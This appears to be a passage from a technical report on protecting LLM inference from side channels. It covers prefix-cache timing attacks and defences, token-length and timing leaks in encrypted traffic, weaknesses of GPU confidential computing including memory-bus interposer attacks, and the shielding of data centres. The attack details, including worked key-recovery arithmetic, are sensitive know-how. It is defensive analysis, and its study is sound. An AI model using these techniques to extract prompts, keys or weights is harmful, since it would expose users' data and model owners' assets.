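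Mirage delays every token in an answer by the same amount. Delaying only the first wouldn't be enough, because the tokens behind it would pile up and arrive in a burst. Mirage also puts simultaneous answers in a random order, which stops attacks like PROMPTPEEK. Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three models, and the highest success rate fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, the time to first token (TTFT) for a sensitive request was 150 milliseconds normally and 418 during an attack. While Mirage delays an answer, the GPU still reuses the cached work, and this reuse matters most under heavy load. In a test with 64 customers sharing one sensitive opening, TTFT was 542 milliseconds without protection, 611 with Mirage and 1,858 with separate caches.

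The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof uses a number δ, the total variation distance between the timings of hits and misses during a lockdown. It is the largest difference in probability that any test could find between the two, so 0 means that they look identical. Yan and Zhang prove that each delayed answer then reveals at most δ bits. To recover a secret of H bits with certainty, an attacker who makes N unprotected guesses first needs a total of at least

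N + (H − N) / δ

requests, if each unprotected guess reveals at most one bit.

The proof doesn't establish that δ is small, so Yan and Zhang estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish delayed hits from genuine misses. The classifier had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and from this they calculate δ as 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. They acknowledge that a better classifier could raise the estimate. Their stronger test, which used the gaps between tokens, had an AUC of 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, and the same formula gives 0.26. Both estimates are rough because the formula is meant for balanced accuracy, not AUC.

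An eight-digit account number contains 26.6 bits if every number is equally likely. Ignoring the free guess, an attacker needs at least about 440 requests to recover it if δ is 0.06, but only about 100 if δ is 0.26. None of the attacks that Yan and Zhang tried came close to these lower limits, but a provider still can't treat 440 as a guaranteed minimum.

The proof also assumes that Mirage recognises the opening as sensitive, counts every guess under the same opening, and leaks no extra information through the later gaps between tokens. An operator can satisfy the first condition by treating everything on a private service as sensitive. Deciding whose guesses to count together is harder. When all users shared one allowance, Mirage delayed 93% of innocent requests in a stress test. Giving each authenticated user a separate allowance removed those delays in a simulation, but would also let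 someone with a hundred accounts make a hundred free guesses.

An attacker might also wait for the count to fall between guesses. This strategy succeeded 76.5% of the time in an idealised test. Yan and Zhang consider the test unrealistic because other traffic would push the victim's text out of the cache during the wait. Whether that happens depends on the service, and Chu and colleagues list DeepSeek's cache as lasting from hours to days. Allowing no free guesses closes both gaps, but every sensitive request then takes as long as it would during an attack.

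| Defence | What an attacker can still learn | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | Nothing about other users from cache hits | TTFT 2% to 46% higher than with full sharing |
| SafeKV | Secrets that the classifier misses | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches |
| KVGov with a later salt | Anything before the salted block | Keeps an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching |
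| CacheSolidarity | Whether the first guess was right; secrets in the first block | TTFT up to 30% lower than with separate caches |
| Mirage | Whether the first guess was right; a small leak from later ones | TTFT within 1.5% of full sharing on public prompts |

The speeds come from different models and workloads, and neither the CacheSolidarity paper nor the Mirage paper tests the other system. For a service with a few high-value customers, separate caches are the safest choice because they don't depend on recognising secrets or predicting how an attacker will guess. Such customers may also have little text in common, in which case separating their caches slows the service very little.

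### Speculative decoding

Caching affects when an answer starts, and speculative decoding affects how fast it continues. At each step, the large model keeps the small draft model's proposals up to the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If it accepts each of k proposals with probability a, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With four proposals, this gives 4.1 tokens per step for predictable text with a = 0.9, and 1.9 for less predictable text with a = 0.5. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, a 300-token answer takes about 2.2 seconds for the predictable text and 4.6 seconds for the less predictable text. An eavesdropper can also see how many tokens arrive together after each step. There are five possible counts here, so each step can leak up to log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

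In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used such timing differences to identify the topic of encrypted conversations, such as medical advice or coding help, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or identify the user's language. Turning off speculative decoding removes this signal but makes answers slower. A service that leaves it on has to send the text in a way that hides how fast the model generates it.

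### Token lengths and topics in encrypted traffic

Encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so it preserves differences in length. Suppose a service sends every token in a separate message, and the wrapping and encryption add 100 bytes to each one. The tokens "Your", " test", " results", " are" and " back", counting the spaces, produce messages of 104, 105, 108, 104 and 105 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts 100 learns the token lengths are 4, 5, 8, 4 and 5.

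Many sentences fit a given sequence of token lengths, but few are likely. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn these sequences back into text. They gave it the preceding sentences as context and trained it on the target assistant's style, since assistants often repeat phrases. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, responded by adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer.

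Whisper Leak, an attack by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, only has to identify a conversation's topic, so it can work even when each packet contains several tokens. For many of the 28 models tested, its classifier found 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, even assuming that only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. At that ratio, a classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms for every real target. The test compared money laundering only with unrelated questions, and distinguishing it from legitimate questions about banking law would probably be harder.

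Microsoft announced that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and its own Azure service had deployed fixes. OpenAI and Azure now add a field of random text to streamed answers, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft no longer considers the attack on Azure a practical risk, though random padding only reduced the leak in the researchers' tests.

### Hiding the size and pace of an answer

Random padding hides the length of individual tokens better than the length of a whole answer. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 32 random bytes to each token of a 400-token answer. The padding for one token varies by about 9 bytes, more than the length of most tokens. Over the whole answer, the variations partly cancel and leave an uncertainty of about √400 × 9 = 180 bytes. If the text contains 1,800 bytes, an eavesdropper can estimate its length to within about 10%. The padding also doesn't hide when each token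 arrives.

| Method | Token lengths | Answer length | Pace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Blurred | Visible | Visible | Some bandwidth |
| Packets of one size | Hidden | Visible | Visible | More bandwidth |
| Several tokens per packet | Only totals visible | Roughly visible | Blurred | Text appears in jumps |
| Packets of one size at a fixed rate | Hidden | Visible unless rounded | Hidden | Slower answers and dummy packets |
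| Whole answer sent at once | Only the total visible | Visible unless rounded | Only the total time visible | Long wait for the first word |

Grouping tokens is easy to combine with padding. At 50 tokens per second, sending them in groups of five delays each token by at most 80 milliseconds, which few readers would notice.

Fixed-rate sending gives the strongest protection for streamed text. The service sends packets of the same size at regular intervals, using dummy packets when no text is ready. The model must nearly always be able to keep up with the chosen rate, or the text will stall. In the speculative decoding example, the model produces about 65 tokens per second for difficult text and 137 for predictable text. A service that sent 60 tokens per second would take 5 seconds to deliver 300 tokens of either kind. The reader loses the benefit of speculative decoding, but the GPU still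 finishes early and can start on another request. RAND goes further and calls for constant inference time.

Dummy packets can also hide TTFT from an eavesdropper if the service starts sending them as soon as the prompt arrives. They don't help against another customer who is testing the prefix cache, because that customer is the intended recipient of the packets and can decrypt them and ignore the dummies. A service therefore needs one of the cache defences as well.

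Sending the whole answer at once hides the length and timing of each token without adding dummy data. But at 65 tokens per second, the user waits 4.6 seconds before seeing any of a 300-token answer. An eavesdropper can still estimate the answer's length from either the total size or the total time.

Rounding answer lengths limits how much they can reveal. If answers can be anywhere from 1 to 4,096 tokens long, the exact length can reveal up to log₂4,096 = 12 bits. If the service rounds every length up to the next power of two, only 13 values remain (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096), which can reveal at most log₂13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A 1,100-token answer, for example, becomes 2,048 tokens long. The rounded length is always less than double the original, because an answer of half the rounded length or less would have been rounded to a smaller power of two.

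The limit applies to each answer, so ten answers could reveal up to 37 bits about a conversation. It holds only if packet sizes and timing reveal nothing else. Rounding to multiples of 256 tokens instead leaves 16 values, or 4 bits, and never adds more than 255 tokens. This adds much less overhead to long answers but more to short ones.

Padding that rounds up response lengths can still reveal a one-bit secret, such as whether the model refused a request. A refusal of 60 tokens rounds up to 64 and an answer of 500 rounds up to 512, so an eavesdropper could tell them apart. A minimum length of 512 tokens would hide the difference. The padding can consist of dummy packets, which use bandwidth but require no computation by the model, and the user's software can show the answer without waiting for them. However, dummy packets don't hide the answer's length from a tenant or operator who can watch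 the GPU, because the model stops running when the real answer ends.

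## What confidential computing protects and what it leaves exposed

Padding and dummy packets don't help against an operator who can read prompts and weights straight from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with two trusted execution environments (TEEs), one in the CPU and one in the GPU. Cryptographic methods could also keep prompts and weights hidden from the operator, without trusted hardware, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. TEEs are much faster, but they leave many of the operator's side channels open.

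### A confidential session, step by step

The host starts a confidential virtual machine using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The processor creates a temporary key for the machine and encrypts everything the machine writes to memory. The hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, still decides when the confidential machine runs and which memory it gets. The hypervisor can therefore record page faults, which Jo and colleagues used to reconstruct prompts processed inside a TDX virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) also cites attacks that run a virtual machine one instruction at a time or read the processor's performance counters.

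In the next step, attestation, the processor signs a report on the firmware and operating system that the virtual machine loaded. Software inside the virtual machine then sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU must include in its own report so that nobody can reuse an old report. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture, and a chain of five certificates links the report's signature to NVIDIA. The verifier checks the chain and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

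Confidential mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register addresses on an H100, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what they mean.

The model's owner keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only after both reports pass. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds a third check, on the program that will use the key, because a cloud administrator may be able to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and take any key released to the machine as a whole. The operator can still see the size of the encrypted model file, which roughly reveals the number of weights.

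To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. The host can see when each transfer happens and how large it is. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable, including sequence numbers and the positions of the next command to read and write. By changing these positions, a hostile host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so the host could learn something about a transfer's size from timing, even without the headers. The researchers couldn't inspect the path that carries prompts and weights, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed.

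The GPU then computes on unencrypted numbers. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. NVIDIA disables precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit leaks, but the GPU's power draw still varies with its workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a B200 in confidential mode drew 545 watts with 16 simultaneous requests and 712 watts with 64. An operator can measure this at the power supply, or pick up the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a nearby antenna, without accessing anything the TEE protects.

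Finally, the answer leaves the virtual machine under TLS, and the operator sees the same packet sizes and timing as any eavesdropper.

### What the makers exclude

Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who tampers with the link to the GPU or removes the GPU from the server, but not one who opens the chip package to probe its memory.

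Designers of complete systems often exclude side channels too. Schambach and colleagues do so explicitly, although their software includes some protection against cache attacks. Forough and colleagues list leakage from token-by-token generation as an open problem. A service can therefore pass attestation and meet its designers' stated security goals while leaking the length of every answer.

### How encrypted memory can reveal its contents

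Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In AES-XTS, the method Intel uses, each 16-byte block P becomes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is encryption with the secret key and T is a value computed from the address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next.

Suppose a program stores a 1 at a fixed address if the model refuses a request and a 0 if it answers. In this example, two characters represent each encrypted block.

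| Request | Stored value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with fresh randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4e | 4e |
| 2 | 0 | 4e | b1 |
| 3 | 1 | a7 | 09 |
| 4 | 0 | 4e | d3 |

Someone who can read the third column knows that request 3 had a different outcome. If request 1 was their own and the model answered it, they also know that 4e means "answered" and can interpret the rest without the key.

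*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided this problem but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Deterministic encryption let Intel extend protection to 1 TB.

A hypervisor could once read a SEV-SNP virtual machine's ciphertext without special equipment, but AMD's latest server processors block this with ciphertext hiding. Model weights may be at risk as well as keys. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights through ciphertext side channels. But a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a simple dictionary like the one above. Keys are easier to recover because the programs that use them handle values from a short list over and over.

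### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the interposer does | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel SGX; a way past SEV-SNP |
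| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Records ciphertext | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from a SEV-SNP virtual machine |

SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects single programs. Intel also uses it to sign attestation reports for TDX. The DDR4 costs come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives one range, $50 to $1,000, for the two attacks together.

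Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to tamper with memory. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks for misdirected addresses. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can save an encrypted block and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt it correctly because the encryption doesn't record which version is the latest. Intel says an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors gives additional protection against this kind of redirection.

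WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. According to TechRadar, it builds a dictionary of ciphertexts for values that commonly occur during signing and matches recorded ciphertexts against it. Most of the same team then extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for recording digital signals.

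The interposer could observe only one of the server's memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to keep fetching that data from memory instead of its cache. The attack therefore requires both administrator and physical access, which a hostile operator has.

The signing program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret one-time number k. To save time, it first computes a table of small multiples of the point and then processes k a few bits at a time, fetching the matching table entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, for instance, the table has 16 entries. By matching each fetched entry's ciphertext to the dictionary, the attackers learn k four bits at a time. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

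s = (z + rd) / k mod n

Here z is a code computed from the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = (sk − z) / r mod n

With toy values of n = 23, z = 5, r = 3 and s = 18, an attacker who learns that k is 4 calculates 18 × 4 − 5 = 67, which is 21 modulo 23. Dividing by 3 gives the private key, 7. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key.

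Constant-time code doesn't prevent this attack. The signing keys extracted from a SEV-SNP virtual machine came from a constant-time program in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Such code keeps addresses and timing fixed, but the values it stores still change, and deterministic encryption reveals when a value repeats. Ciphertext hiding didn't help either, because it stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext but doesn't stop a device on the memory bus.

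### What this means for GPU attestation

With Intel's key, the attackers could sign false reports for any computer. They then presented a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in another machine as their own. Users would have seen a valid confidential GPU, while the workloads, including a front end for a language model, ran without any TEE protection. The attack worked without breaking the GPU or its keys because the verification relied on a supposedly protected virtual machine to confirm which GPU it was using.

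An attacker could therefore pass both checks and receive the decryption key for the model's weights on an unprotected machine. If the model's owner accepts reports from every genuine Intel chip, the attacker can forge them with any one compromised processor, even one outside the owner's data centre.

Neither manufacturer plans a fix. In its response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope, and it told the researchers that an update can't change the encryption in current processors. *TEE.fail* recommends checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Some services that use TEEs have begun to do both, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also addresses how to verify that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. A list is practical for a few high-value systems, because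 their owner knows every machine. But it means trusting whoever guards the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

Physical security doesn't stop software attacks on attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor and extracts the secret used to derive its attestation keys. The attack needs no interposer, so an owner who relies on a list of trusted processors also has to consider who has had administrator access to them.

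### How much confidential mode slows a model

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows communication with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They ran the same models on the same B200 server with protection on and off. Each instruction from the host to start a piece of GPU work took about 12 microseconds longer. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 such instructions per decoding step, which adds

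185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

and accounts for nearly all of the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. Software can avoid most of this by recording a series of instructions once and replaying them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. It should also give the host fewer separate events to time.

Confidential mode also makes the GPU wait while each token is copied back to the host. A software patch moves this copying into the background. When several GPUs work together, encrypting the traffic between them slows it by 10% to 18%, and the patches can't prevent this. Operators can limit the effect by dividing the model in a way that needs less traffic between GPUs.

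*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of a rented Google Cloud machine, and NVIDIA has published measurements of its own B300 GPUs.

| Test | Conditions | Change with confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | Throughput 1.5% lower on four GPUs, about 3% on eight |
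| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model | Throughput 34% to 39% lower |
| NVIDIA | B300s, 397-billion-parameter model, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | Throughput 1.0% to 7.5% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | Throughput 15% and 17% lower; TTFT 22% and 28% longer |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8-billion-parameter model, 128-token prompts and answers | Throughput 63% lower for single requests, 35% lower for batches of 64 |

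Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. The table instead gives the drop as a percentage of the unprotected speed.

The lowest figures depend on favourable workloads and come from two companies that sell confidential computing products. On the same eight B200s, the slowdown rose to 14% when answers were 256 tokens long. The explanation is still plausible, because the stock B200 result is close to the H200 result for large batches, which suggests that software accounts for more of the difference than the GPU generation does. An owner with recent hardware and well-tuned software can reasonably expect a slowdown below 10% for long answers, but should measure it on their own traffic.

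Loading a model also takes longer. In one test, data moved from host to GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6, so 140 GB of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. This matters little if the weights then stay on the GPU, but a service that keeps moving its KV cache to host memory would be slowed each time. The operator could also see how much data the service was moving.

None of these figures includes defences against side channels. The oblivious tokeniser, fixed-rate packets and separate caches described earlier would add their own overhead.

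### Taking the host processor out of the trusted part

NVIDIA's design needs a TEE in the host processor, so a break in that TEE exposes the model even if the GPU is secure. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence by modifying the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), so that users need to trust only the NPU.

The weights and the user's data arrive encrypted, and the host never has the keys. Before the NPU decrypts anything, it cuts off the host's access to the memory it will use, and it restores access only after encrypting the results. The host could try to add a task, such as copying the weights out, so the NPU checks the list of tasks and the code for each one before the model starts. Inference took 0.91% longer for a 125-million-parameter model and 0.028% longer for an 8-billion-parameter one, both with inputs of about 2,000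 tokens.

With Ascend-CC, an interposer on the host's memory would see only data that the model's owner or the user had encrypted, and an attacker would gain nothing by stealing the host processor's attestation key. Ascend-CC also gives the whole NPU to one customer at a time, which removes the side channels between tenants. But Dhar and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model, and the host can still time each run and measure the NPU's power. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on a chip with 32 GB of memory. A larger model would need several NPUs, and the connections between them would need protection too.

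### Limiting what one broken machine reveals

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer. In their comparison of confidential systems, Dhar and colleagues list it as protecting a whole machine, with custom Apple chips that contain both the processor and the NPU. Data passing between the two therefore doesn't cross an exposed PCIe link.

Apple also tries to make a physical attack less rewarding. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the user's device encrypts each request for a small group of machines whose attestation it has checked. The machine that answers is meant to keep no data after it responds. Someone who secretly opened one of a thousand equally busy machines would see about 0.1% of the requests and couldn't choose which users they came from.

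Spreading requests across more machines in this way makes each user harder to target, but it doesn't protect the weights. Unless several machines share the work of running a model, each one needs all of the model's weights. A thief therefore has to break into only one machine, and adding machines gives the thief more places to try.

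## Shielding, filtering and isolating the facility

An attacker who can't enter the building has to pick up a chip's emissions from outside. During the Second World War, Bell Labs discovered that outsiders could pick up emissions from encryption machines it had sold to the US military. To convince the army, its engineers recorded signals for an hour from a building about 80 feet from a message centre in New York. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text, according to *TEMPEST*, a history that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007. TEMPEST, the agency's code name for the problem, now also refers to government standards for preventing and measuring such emissions.

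Bell Labs proposed shielding the machine with metal to block radio waves, filtering signals on wires, and drowning out the signal with others. The army rejected the shielded machine because it trapped heat and was hard to repair and operate. The army instead told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across. A later rule let them either guard 200 feet in every direction or run at least ten teletypewriters at once. The rule used 200 feet because that was the largest distance most stations could manage.

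*Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), notes that cloud data centres get some protection against emissions collection by accident, because they run many machines together and keep outsiders at a distance. It adds that attackers rarely need to collect emissions because ordinary cyberattacks work so well. Shielding the building therefore matters mainly for systems that are already hard to hack.

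### Ways out of the building

Signals leave a facility as radio waves and as variations in the current that its machines draw through the power cables. Emissions also induce small currents in nearby metal, such as a telephone line, a water pipe or the metal screen around a data cable. A network cable carrying encrypted data can therefore also carry an unencrypted signal out of the building on its metal screen. The NSA history gives ranges of half a mile or more through the air and a mile or more along wires and pipes, though these were for electromechanical machines with much cruder switching than modern chips. ModelSpy, the radio attack on GPUs, was already inaccurate at 7 metres.

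*Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) describes wires as a more serious threat than air because signals travel along them so efficiently. Currie is a director of a company that makes filters for wires, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the ranges above are consistent with it.

Security engineers call equipment "red" if it handles unencrypted secrets and "black" if it handles only public or encrypted data. Keeping the two apart stops red signals from getting onto black cables, which nobody guards. A black cable that passes close to red equipment counts as red. A radio transmitter near red equipment is especially dangerous because it can pick up a red signal, amplify it and broadcast it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, applies the same division to AI data centres and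 bans all wireless devices from red zones.

Optical fibre removes one of these routes because glass doesn't conduct electricity. A fibre cable can leave the red zone without carrying induced currents if it has no metal strengthening or screen.

### Decibels and distance

Engineers measure how much a barrier weakens a signal in decibels (dB). If a barrier divides the signal's power by r, its attenuation is

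10 × log₁₀(r) dB

A wall that lets through a fifth of a signal's power attenuates it by 7 dB, about as much as 20 cm of concrete block does. An attenuation of 10 dB divides the power by 10, 20 dB divides it by 100, and 100 dB divides it by ten billion. The total attenuation of successive barriers is the sum of their values in decibels.

An eavesdropper needs a good enough signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), estimates it by adding up everything that helps and hinders the attacker. With his figures, an attacker who moves from 1 metre away to 100 metres away can recover nearly all of the loss:

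| Change | Effect on SNR |
|---|---|
| Distance grows from 1 to 100 metres | −40 dB |
| One or two walls | −5 dB |
| Group of six directional antennas | +16 dB |
| Averaging 500 recordings | +27 dB |
| Total | −2 dB |

The antennas would fit behind a window or inside a van. Averaging N recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 × log₁₀(N) dB, but only if the chip repeats the same computation and the attacker can align the recordings. Kuhn also warns that ordinary certification for radio interference does not show that equipment is safe from eavesdropping. The certification limits are meant to protect radio and television reception, and an eavesdropper can use much weaker signals in a quiet part of the spectrum.

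### Enclosures and filters

A closed metal box blocks radio waves extremely well. Based on figures in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), one millimetre of steel would absorb over 1,200 dB of an 800 MHz signal. Almost all of the signal that escapes gets out through doors, seams, cables and pipes.

*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, compares measurements from two secure facilities. One was designed to NSA 94-106, which requires 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. The other had foil-lined walls of a type in ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' building rules, and its attenuation was on average at least 55 dB lower. It had shielded doors and filters, but also windows, and ICD 705 walls have screws through the foil. Its target was only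 10 to 30 dB, so it may still have performed as designed, but a buyer who assumes that an ICD 705 room meets the NSA specification would be badly wrong. An attacker can make up for 45 dB of attenuation by averaging about 32,000 recordings, while 100 dB takes ten billion. Averaging BarraCUDA's 20 million traces would make up for 73 dB.

Power cables need low-pass filters, which let slow changes through and block fast ones. Currie gives 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz as the benchmark for a filter on a building's supply. Ordinary interference filters stop working far below 10 GHz. The filter has to let the supply's own 50 or 60 Hz through, so slow changes in power draw still get out, including those that show how busy the machines are. Hiding these changes would take a battery or a dummy load that keeps the total draw constant.

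### How attenuation and noise cap a leak

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate, C, at which any signal can carry information through random noise:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is a plain ratio, not in decibels. When the noise is much stronger than the signal, C is roughly 1.44 × B × SNR, so another 10 dB of either attenuation or noise cuts the maximum rate to a tenth. Averaging recordings doesn't get around the limit, because collecting more of them takes more time.

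A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters contains 560 billion bits. Copying it at 5 kilobits per second takes 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years. The table assumes a band 1 GHz wide.

| SNR | Highest rate | Time for the model | Time for a 600-character prompt | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 gigabit/s | 9 minutes | 0.005 ms | 0.0003 ms |
| −20 dB | 14 megabits/s | 11 hours | 0.3 ms | 0.02 ms |
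| −40 dB | 144 kilobits/s | 45 days | 33 ms | 2 ms |
| −54.6 dB | 5 kilobits/s | 3.5 years | 1 second | 0.05 seconds |
| −60 dB | 1.4 kilobits/s | 12 years | 3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

These times are for a transmitter that uses the band perfectly. An accidental leak is normally far slower, because nobody has arranged the chip's emissions to carry information efficiently. But, as with the covert channel between GPU partitions, a rate far too slow to leak a whole model is more than enough for a key or a short prompt. At 5 kilobits per second, the 16 million adapter weights in the earlier example would take about seven hours at 8 bits each. To stop a whole key from leaking in a day, the owner would have to hold the leak below 0.003 bits per second, which needs another 62 dB. Masking the computation that uses the key may well be easier.

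### Limiting ordinary output

A thief who controls software inside the facility doesn't need emissions to steal data if the network connection is fast enough. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network where the model runs. A hardware limit still holds even if the thief takes over the software undetected. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks.

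Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than its useful output. An answer at 50 tokens per second, with four bytes per token, uses 1.6 kilobits per second, so a 5-kilobit limit would serve three people at once. If the limit were high enough for 1,000 people, an attacker could extract the 70-billion-parameter model in four days and a trillion-parameter model in about two months. The limit therefore suits a laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research much better than a public chat service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They haven't yet set any thresholds.

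### Shielding racks of AI chips

Current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions except for classified work, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The SL5 draft calls for racks shielded to NSA 94-106 in every weight enclave. Some enclosures already achieve 100 dB of shielding, but MIRI points out that this is harder for AI racks because they need openings for strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical links.

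A metal honeycomb lets air through but blocks radio waves that are too long to fit inside its narrow tubes. A round tube 5 mm wide blocks frequencies below about 35 GHz. At 10 GHz, it attenuates the signal by roughly 30 dB for every 5 mm of length, so a panel 2 cm thick gives about 120 dB. The panel also restricts airflow, so the fans have to work harder.

Cooling water pipes are harder to shield. Radio waves are up to nine times shorter in water, so they can pass through much narrower tubes, and the same 5 mm tube blocks only frequencies below about 4 GHz. The designer has to split the flow into finer channels, which need more pumping. A metal pipe can also carry currents out. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988) requires builders to break the electrical connection along every pipe, vent and duct within two inches of the outside of the shield.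 MIRI suggests letting the water fall through the air into a clear plastic tank inside the enclosure. The air gap interrupts electrical signals and sound, and the clear tank lets inspectors see any cable hidden in the water.

Filters are available for high currents, up to 4,800 amps in Currie's range, but they waste some power, take up space and let low-frequency signals through. MIRI calculates that a 10 kHz band could carry 10 kilobits per second at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB and 67 kilobits per second at 20 dB. At these rates, the 64 power cables in a group of eight racks could together carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. MIRI estimates that adding random noise to each cable could cut its capacity to tens of bits per second.

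An optical fibre needs only a narrow metal tube to pass through the shield, but a training cluster may have hundreds of fibres. Untrusted equipment could also hide data in an unused wavelength of light or in tiny timing changes. Devices that convert the light to an electrical signal and back would remove most of this hidden data, provided a trusted party controls them. A self-contained group of racks used only to answer requests would need a handful of these devices, compared with hundreds for a training cluster.

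### A cheaper design that tolerates small leaks

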